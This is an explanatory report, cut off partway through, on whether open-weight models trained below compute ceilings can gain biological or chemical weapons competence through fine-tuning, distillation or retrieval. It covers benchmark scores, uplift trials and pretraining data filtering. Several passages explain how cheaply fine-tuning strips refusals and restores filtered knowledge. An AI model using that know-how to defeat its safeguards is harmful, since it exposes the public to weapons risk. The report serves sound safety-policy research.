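# Can AI models trained below a compute ceiling gain biological or chemical weapons competence afterwards?

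## What does a training-compute ceiling limit, and what can happen after training?

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on the total computation a developer may use to train one AI model. People propose such limits partly to keep AI models from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons. A regulator restricts the computation in the hope of indirectly restricting what the model can do, including anything dangerous.

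However, a model can still change after its developer has finished with it. Anyone who has a copy can train it further on new material or give it documents and software to use, usually for a small fraction of what the original training cost. If these later steps can supply the competence the ceiling is meant to prevent, the ceiling provides less protection than it appears to.

### What the ceiling counts

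A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten or in exaFLOP (10^18 FLOP). Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total arithmetic used in training.

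For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts the operations per parameter for each token: about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation in the annex for "dense" models, in which the model uses every parameter for every token. They accept estimates with an error margin of 30%.

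Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That run would exceed 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling above which the draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* would prohibit training. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence. The run would stay under 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. To get below 10^24, the developer could keep all 70 billion parameters and stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens, or keep all the text and shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters. A compute ceiling therefore does not fix the size of a model. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters used more compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP), because its developer trained it on eleven times as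 much text.

### Why limit computation to prevent weapons uplift?

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they have. Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations and doesn't measure knowledge of biology or chemistry, so it can be linked to weapons uplift only through a model's general ability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe this link in three steps. More training compute correlates with lower loss (the model's error in predicting text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk if someone misuses the model. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

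The middle of that chain has decent evidence. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for several thousand models on six public tests. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the attainable score, defined as the score that only about one model in fifty exceeds. The attainable score rises with compute along an S-shaped curve. At 10^24 FLOP, it is about 56% on a broad test of academic knowledge, 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. On four of the six tests, a curve they fitted to earlier models also described the next generation well. Mathematics was the main exception, where later models did better than the curve predicted.

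A model's abilities also tend to rise together. If they didn't, we could infer little about its ability in any one subject from a cap on general training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to try to reproduce the model's scores on 38 tests. On tests with more than 25 scores to compare, that number accounted for about 71% of the variation on average. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues reduced their six tests to a few underlying factors, only the leading factor rose clearly with pretraining compute.

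But a worry about weapons would concern the remaining variation. Ho and colleagues found that some models scored well above prediction in coding and others in tasks with images, probably because their developers had aimed for that. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They find that compute helps to predict performance over many tasks together but is not a reliable guide to performance on a single one. Hazardous competence in one branch of biology is much nearer to a single task than to an average over many, so the regularity that supports a ceiling is weakest for the kind of competence the ceiling would be meant to limit here.

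The case for a compute ceiling is also practical. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which come through a narrow supply chain. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML builds. A regulator may therefore be able to locate the big clusters. Erben and colleagues list further ways to catch an undeclared run: cloud companies could identify their largest customers, employees could report violations under legal protection, and a model that performs too well for its declared compute could trigger an inquiry. They doubt that comprehensive checking is feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. Still, compute is easier to assess than a model's knowledge of chemistry, because a developer can estimate compute before a run begins and outsiders can check it without seeing the data or the code.

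Under MIRI's draft, a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring would be too slow to train the 70-billion-parameter model above in any practical amount of time. The draft would bring any cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips (a standard NVIDIA model) under monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025. If they run at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 25 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

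Even supporters of compute rules expect this advantage to fade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that progress in hardware and software keeps lowering the hardware cost of any given level of ability, which brings risky abilities within reach of computing power too common to govern. Heim and Koessler support a compute threshold rather than a ceiling. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and base decisions about safeguards mostly on tests of what each model can do.

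### What can change after training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, is usually by far the largest. During it, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection and gains most of its general knowledge. Post-training is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations. They differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect.

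Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1% would occupy those sixteen chips for about three months and 0.01% for less than a day. Some developers now use a larger share (Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model), but small jobs remain possible and leave inspectors little to find. The gains can be out of proportion to the compute used. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

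How the developer releases a model determines who can train it further. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers controls every change to them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with suitable hardware, run or retrain it without asking or telling the developer. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, by Pistillo and Villalobos's count.

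Someone who wants a model to do better in a specialist field has three main routes.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as the literature of one discipline. It changes the model's weights, so any copy of the fine-tuned model includes those changes.

In distillation, a model (the student) trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). This also changes the student's weights, but it differs from other routes because another model has written or graded the training data. The teacher may have been trained with far more compute than the ceiling allows.

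Retrieval gives a model documents to read while it answers, for instance from a search engine or a private library, without changing its weights. The model often receives other software tools as well.

### Bringing out an ability, or adding one

Suppose a model's pretraining data included thousands of knitting patterns. When asked for a sock pattern, it usually rambles and leaves out the heel, and only one attempt in fifty gives a pattern that a knitter could follow. After fine-tuning on a few hundred well-laid-out patterns, nearly every attempt works. The model could already write sock patterns, and fine-tuning made that ability dependable. This is called elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model already has but does not show.

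Now suppose that a knitting guild invents a stitch and describes it only in a members' newsletter, which was in nobody's training data. Thousands of attempts fail. Training on the newsletter might teach the model the stitch, and that would be acquisition, because the model now has knowledge that it did not have before. (Pasting the newsletter into the question may get the same answer without the model acquiring anything, and the knitter will not care about the difference.)

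Both cases look alike on a graph of test scores before and after training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, who say "creation" for acquisition, therefore argue that a higher score is not enough to show that a model has gained something new. Their test is whether the original model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic number of attempts. They support it with a piece of mathematics. When reinforcement learning holds a model close to its starting point, as it commonly does, the ideal result is

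new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

where R is the reward for that answer and β sets how tightly the training ties the model to its original behaviour. The formula is a multiplication. It can turn a one-in-ten-thousand answer into a common one, but it has nothing to work on where the old probability is effectively zero. To get past that point the model needs something from outside: new data, a search procedure, a tool, a stronger teacher. Fine-tuning can fall on either side, depending on what its data contain. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws the same line, between fine-tuning that surfaces latent abilities and fine-tuning that imparts new ones, and treats it as essential to evaluating what models can do.

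The line between eliciting an ability and adding one is less sharp than the knitting example suggests. Language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so "could already produce" always means within some number of attempts, and Li and Liu accept that there is no single right way to measure this. Elicitation can also be harmful without adding anything new. If a garment takes forty steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about one garment in 7,500. At 95% a step, it finishes about one in eight. The model may have become useful in practice without learning any new fact about wool.

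The distinction matters for a compute ceiling because the two cases call for different safeguards. If later training only elicits what is already in the model, a regulator can estimate roughly how dangerous it could become by trying hard to draw out everything in the finished model, and pretraining compute plausibly sets that limit. If later training can also add knowledge with little compute, no test at release can establish how dangerous the model could become, because that depends on which texts and teachers someone finds afterwards.

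The results from Zhang and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that ordinary post-training improves reasoning a great deal but adds little to what a model knows. A compute ceiling would then limit stored knowledge most. On their test of academic knowledge, models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the best post-trained models, whereas in mathematics and instruction following they scored far below them. By the latest period in the data, the attainable score for a model of 13 billion parameters was about 94% on hard mathematics but only about 52% on academic knowledge, although the knowledge score had risen from about 15%. None of the six tests concerns weapons, and the curves reflect only what the developers in the sample happened to do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a kind of training rare in their sample could beat the estimated boundary, and fine-tuning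 on a narrow specialist literature may well be one.

The question is whether a model trained below a compute ceiling stays below the level of competence that the ceiling is meant to prevent. Competence has to include whatever an outsider could realistically add through further training, a stronger teacher model or a library of documents, because someone who wants a weapon has no reason to use the model as released. Researchers also need to measure competence without creating the danger themselves, so they mostly use proxy benchmarks, which are tests of related knowledge or skill that are safe to publish or administer.

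## How capable are models below the ceiling before anyone modifies them?

Some proxy benchmarks resemble practical weapons work much more closely than others, and a model can look expert on one kind but mediocre on another.

### What the tests measure

The simplest tests check factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has separate sets of four-option questions on biology and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a prerequisite for it, and the experts who wrote them left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish.

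SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has written several troubleshooting tests, which cover laboratory practice. Each question lists between four and ten statements about a method or a failed experiment, and the model gets a mark only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Even a question with four statements has 16 possible selections, so random guessing earns at most about 6%, compared with 25% on WMDP.

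In a more demanding kind of test, the model has to find the error in a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, describes one such test. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced realistic mistakes and described how the experiment then failed. The model has to work out what went wrong and explain the fix in its own words.

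The last kind requires long written answers. Experts prepare a marking scheme that lists the points a good answer must contain, and a marker, often another language model, compares the model's answer with it. OpenAI used one of its own models as the marker and checked that model's marks against those of a biosecurity expert.

Whether models appear to outperform most experts can depend on which test a regulator looks at. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, every model in OpenAI's 2025 comparison beat the score that only the top fifth of PhD experts reached (63%). On a written test about repairing published protocols, none of them matched the median expert (42%). On the test built from private procedures, they all scored below the top fifth of experts (36.4%). The tests differed in their questions as well as their format, so format may not explain the whole gap.

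### Why a score is only a proxy

Some of what a multiple-choice test measures is skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that anyone who always chooses the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. That takes no biology at all. (Presumably the people who wrote the questions qualified the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones.)

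This changes what a given score means. Suppose a model knows some share k of the answers and guesses the rest, and that its guesses succeed with probability g. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × g

A model that scores 50% knows about a third of the answers if it guesses at random when unsure (g = 0.25), but only about 7% if it has learned to guess the longest answer (g = 0.46). Real models will fall somewhere between these, and we can't tell where from the score alone.

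O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together, so it cannot compare them. Most published WMDP scores come from the full public set. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a further weakness of that set. If the pretraining data contain text resembling the test questions, the model's score will overstate its ability.

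Comparisons with experts also need care, because SecureBio's experts answered only questions matched to their own specialities, while a model answers all of them. An expert who does badly on a written test can still notice in a laboratory that a sample looks wrong, a skill that none of these tests measures.

### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. Everyone worked without human guidance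 on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the steps of producing a virus, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These results show no sign of uplift, but only nine people finished, so different outcomes for one or two participants could have reversed the order.

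Results on the individual tasks suggest slightly more benefit from the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with language models also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models reduced success.

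The trial is decent evidence that language models in mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chance of success on a typical task, but it is poor evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

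Hong and colleagues also supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and set the steps as separate tasks, so the trial leaves out much of what a real project would involve. The participants were also novices at using language models for this kind of work. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial included no trained biologists, who can tell a wrong answer from a right one and might gain more from the same model or need it less.

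Hong and colleagues used the leading closed models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. They chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores did not obviously carry over to laboratory work.

### Where open-weight models fall against 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, usually with the 6ND rule. Many leading open-weight models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N counts only the parameters in use, called active parameters. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so

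C ≈ 6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table gives similar estimates for other models. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, published the figures for the two Qwen3 models and Trinity Large. The other estimates come from applying 6ND to numbers the developers reported in Kimi Team's *Technical Report of Kimi K2* (2025) and, for the two DeepSeek models, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026).

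| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | over 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 or more |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
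| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 or more |

On these estimates, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted every model in the table, including several of the strongest open-weight models of their time, while a ceiling of 10^24 would have permitted only the smallest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025.

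These figures are rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, puts the multiplier in the formula between 5 and 8, with 6 as its baseline. Beam stays on the same side of both lines across that range, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro could fall on either side of one, because its estimate runs from 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25.

The larger problem is that the estimates can leave out whole stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small model, describes its own 6ND figures as "an estimate, not a measured total". It excludes reinforcement learning for its own model, and the stages it counts for other models vary. Leaving out reinforcement learning used to matter little, but Reflection AI ran Beam's on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or roughly seven million chip-hours. The whole training run for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models,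 took 2.1 million chip-hours on an older chip. Beam's true total could therefore be several times the figure in the table, and a regulator could not decide whether Beam was legal without knowing whether the ceiling covers reinforcement learning.

gpt-oss-120b itself is hard to place. If its chips ran at half their peak speed, 2.1 million chip-hours come to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But the model has only 5.1 billion active parameters, and by the 6ND rule it would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach even 10^24. OpenAI says only that it used "trillions". The chips may have run far below half speed, or later training may account for much of the time. Depending on the method of counting, this model could fall on either side of a 10^24 ceiling. Its smaller sibling, gpt-oss-20b, took almost ten times fewer chip-hours and is probably below 10^24 by either method.

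### What these models score

Reflection AI tested Beam and twelve other open-weight models, all unmodified and without tools, on four of SecureBio's biology tests and the chemistry part of WMDP. The expert figures are SecureBio's reference scores, which are not all the same kind of average. There is no expert figure for chemistry.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Highest of 13 models |
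|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems, written answers | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| WMDP chemistry, multiple choice | 408 | none | 62.4% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) |

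The biology scores are high for models of this size. All 13 models scored above the expert reference on general molecular biology and on laboratory work with human pathogens. The lowest score on the pathogen test was 48.3%, compared with 31% for experts. With so few questions, differences of a few points between models mean little, but this 17-point gap is harder to dismiss.

That group includes gpt-oss-120b, which might fall below 10^24 FLOP, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of its pretraining data. This model is the nearest thing to evidence about the lower ceiling, and there is much less evidence on models clearly below 10^24. OpenAI ran its biological tests on gpt-oss-120b but not on gpt-oss-20b, which scores 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80.1% for the larger model. Using far less compute, O'Brien and colleagues trained a model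 with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the same rule. They stopped when it reached about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, barely above the score from picking the longest answer.

Between 10^24 and 10^25, more pretraining compute does not clearly improve performance in biology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly three times Beam's estimated pretraining compute, yet both scored 52% on virology and were within half a point of each other on the advanced research problems. This compares only two models, and Beam's heavy reinforcement learning makes the effect of pretraining compute harder to isolate. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that compute is a poor guide to performance on a single subject.

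Estimating training compute for several of the top scorers, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, would require figures from their developers' reports. There appears to be no public estimate for Kimi K3 either. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but estimating its compute requires the number of active parameters and training tokens. The highest scores in the table therefore cannot count as evidence about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

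The chemistry evidence is much weaker than the biology evidence. It comes from one public multiple-choice test with no expert baseline, in the same format as the biology set that can be exploited by picking the longest answer. Reflection AI concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The test could hardly have shown anything else, because material too sensitive to publish was removed from it.

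No independent body appears to have published the same tests on these 13 models. SecureBio wrote the biology tests, but Reflection AI ran them and had a stake in the outcome. It justified releasing Beam by arguing that the model adds little to what other open-weight models already offer, and high scores for competitors support that argument. OpenAI brought in SecureBio as an outside assessor for gpt-oss-120b, but the model card only summarizes SecureBio's findings.

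A model that knows the answer may still refuse to give it. Reflection AI also measured refusals, using 398 high-risk requests that SecureBio thinks a model should turn down from a general user. Beam refused about 65% of them, while ten of the other twelve models refused 36% or fewer. For most of these models, refusals therefore block little of the measured competence, even before anyone alters the weights.

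Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty novices with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a high-risk project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group had the higher average, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of its points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial cannot measure uplift because it had no group working without a model. The results do suggest that most complete beginners make no progress in five hours with either model, and that an occasional one does much better.

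### How quickly the starting point is moving

Models below a fixed legal ceiling become more capable over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, averaged each model's scores on six general tests for over 5,000 open models, then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

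That result has several limits as evidence about weapons. The six tests cover skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on them. An average of 35% was also well below the highest on the list, 52%. Puri focuses on models under 30 billion parameters and simulates their misuse for fraud, disinformation and deepfakes, but he tested no biological or chemical tasks.

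Training compute also depends on more than model size. Qwen3-8B has fewer active parameters than Trinity Large but took more compute to train, so a tenfold drop in size can come with a much smaller drop in compute.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a closer measure, estimating that better training methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. DeepSeek V3, for example, became the best open pretrained model with about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^24 a little over two years from now. This again describes general ability. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for biology or chemistry, and it could be slower if specialist knowledge depends more on how much a model can store than on how well it reasons.

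The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones also changes over time. O'Brien and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, put the lag at six to twelve months. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported scores of 54 for the two best open-weight models on its index of general ability, and 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the leading closed model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with estimated compute close to 10^25, scored 52. All three open models had come out the week before, so the timing of the comparison favored them. Kimi K3 later came closer to the best closed models on some tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, at its release, was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an evaluation of office work.

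If open-weight models also trail closed ones by six to twelve months in biology, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are at least as capable as the closed models that Hong's participants used in the summer of 2025. Those models helped the participants modestly at most, which is some reassurance about what a novice can do with an unmodified open-weight model of roughly that level, but less about the newest ones. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but it has not yet published results.

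## Can fine-tuning on specialist literature add knowledge a model lacks?

The scores above are for open-weight models as their developers released them. Experiments show that further training on a field's specialist papers can teach a model facts it lacked, sometimes with surprisingly little text. There is much less evidence that such training improves a model's laboratory judgement, such as working out why an experiment failed.

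### How further training changes a model

Fine-tuning on text works in the same way as pretraining, one predicted token at a time. The loss on each token is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training software works out for each weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and adjusts the weight accordingly.

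In the made-up sentence "The lighthouse at Skarvik dates from 1911", a model that has never read about Skarvik can still predict that a year follows "from". It might give 1911 a probability of 1 in 200, for a loss of about 5.3. Training on several accounts of the lighthouse could teach it the date, raising the probability of 1911 to perhaps 9 in 10 and lowering the loss to about 0.1.

However, training stores the fact through small changes to a great many weights that the model also uses for other things, so learning it can damage what the model already knows. The model may also learn to complete the sentence without learning to use the fact. For example, it may still guess when asked which lighthouse on that coast is the oldest.

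Removing a model's refusals is far easier than teaching it a subject. Refusal is one habit that covers thousands of different questions, and the knowledge behind it is still in the weights, so every training example can help weaken that habit. Unrelated facts have to be learned separately, because learning the date of the Skarvik lighthouse doesn't help a model learn the date of the bridge in the next town. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from a survey of earlier work that a few hundred fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) or fewer can undo safeguards added after pretraining. These safeguards include methods meant to erase knowledge, which often only hide it.

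How much new material a model can store also depends on how many numbers the training may change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, a popular and cheaper method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If a layer of the model holds its weights in a grid W with d rows and d columns, the add-on turns the grid into

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,000 and r = 10, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers in that grid, while the add-on has 80,000, or half a percent as many. Whatever the add-on learns must also be a mixture of ten patterns. A change of habit may well fit into that, but thousands of unrelated facts may not. Dan Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found such a trade-off in programming and mathematics. At the usual small sizes,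 add-ons learned less than full fine-tuning did, and they also did less damage to what the model could do before. A safety test that tries only small add-ons could therefore underestimate what further training can teach.

### Testing a model that never saw the subject

Outsiders rarely know what a model's pretraining text contained, so they can't easily tell whether fine-tuning added a fact or only elicited it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) describes one way to check. Researchers take facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of different lighthouses, then fine-tune the model on some and test it on the rest. If it improves on the rest, the model probably contained those facts before fine-tuning.

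Data filtering gives a cleaner test. Before pretraining, researchers remove the text on a chosen subject, and they train a twin of the model on the full collection for comparison. If fine-tuning on that subject later brings the filtered model level with its twin, the model has acquired the difference from the new text. (This assumes that the filter caught nearly everything, and that the test measures knowledge of the subject.)

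The best-known experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the data. For the strictest version, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9% from the final part. They topped up the remaining data so that every version trained on the same number of tokens.

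They then tested the models on their cleaned multiple-choice version of the WMDP biology questions and on the 1,076-question version, which never shows the options together. In that version, each answer is scored separately by the probability the model assigns to its wording. Random guessing would score about 25% on both.

Filtering lowered the model's score to chance, from 36.3% to 24.4%, when answers were rated separately, but only from 43.0% to 35.4% on multiple choice. The filtered model may have gained some real knowledge from text the filter missed, or it may just have been good at choosing between options. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by less than two points, so the filter was fairly precise.

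The fine-tuning then used about 305 million tokens of related scientific text, roughly 0.06% of the amount used in pretraining. Experts had already collected and labelled these papers, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions came from the same body of papers. This made the text close to the best available for raising this particular score.

### Resistance or recovery?

O'Brien and colleagues present the outcome as resistance to fine-tuning. Every model improved, but the filtered ones remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the same run was enough to recover the lost performance, and that the computing costs less than $100 if the text is already available.

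One published result supports the second reading, on one of the two formats. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the experiment, released a version of the strictly filtered model saved partway through a full fine-tuning run. The table compares the scores in its model card, *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*, with the original paper's scores on separately rated answers. The card's figures for the unmodified models differ from the paper's by up to about a point.

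| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered, before fine-tuning | Filtered, best saved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.6% | 43.4% |
| Biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | none published |
| Broad academic knowledge | 45.1% | 44.3% | 42.7% |

After fine-tuning, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. It answered four more of the 868 questions correctly, but that difference is too small to be meaningful, and its score may be partly luck because EleutherAI picked this version for scoring highest. Even allowing for that, fine-tuning closed most or all of the gap.

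This is compatible with the original curves. O'Brien and colleagues plot the average of four runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with low-rank add-ons, so one full run could reach the baseline while the average stayed below it. The add-on runs may have learned less and lowered the average, but there are no separate results to confirm this. The unfiltered model also improved with fine-tuning, so a filtered model can match the unfiltered model as released and still trail one given the same extra training.

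When answers were rated separately, the filtered models rose from chance but stayed below the baseline for the whole run. That format deserves more weight as a measure of knowledge, because a multiple-choice score can rise without any new facts. O'Brien and colleagues found this by accident when they tried to implant wrong beliefs in filtered models by training them on biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. The test scores often went up. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the apparent recovery after training on genuine papers may have the same cause.

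Still, at least part of the gain was probably new knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated text did not change their scores. If the facts had been hidden in the weights, some would probably have resurfaced, as they did in models where the researchers had only suppressed the same knowledge after pretraining.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Filtering made the knowledge more than ten times harder to restore than the best post-training methods did, but a determined person with the right papers could probably still restore much of it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 305 million tokens "is not a very large amount" and that anyone able to start such a run could afford to continue it. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good text. The papers and test questions in WMDP cost over $200,000 to assemble, and O'Brien and colleagues think a comparable training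 collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Hazardous material would presumably be harder to gather than a harmless proxy, but nobody has measured how much the collection's quality affects the result.

Recovery speed is also an imperfect measure of what the filter removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that in short runs on these same models, the numerical arrangement of the weights can affect the ranking too.

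The filtered model also recovered only to a low level. After correcting for random guesses, its score of 43% means it could answer about a quarter of the questions, up from roughly 13% before fine-tuning. That is about what a small, lightly trained model would have managed without the filtering. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can replace missing pretraining data. The more important question for a compute ceiling is how far fine-tuning could lift a model above the level that its pretraining compute would normally allow, and the experiment gives little idea of that.

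### Does relearning get harder as models grow?

Two studies from 2026 examined relearning in models of several sizes, using ordinary medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Medical knowledge is harmless to test, and small models can learn enough of it for its loss to be measurable.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They labelled individual tokens as medical so that they could filter those tokens without discarding whole documents. If a history of a war contains one paragraph about infected wounds, a document-level filter has to discard the whole history or keep the paragraph. In one version, Rathi and Radford left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train it to predict them. In another, they replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

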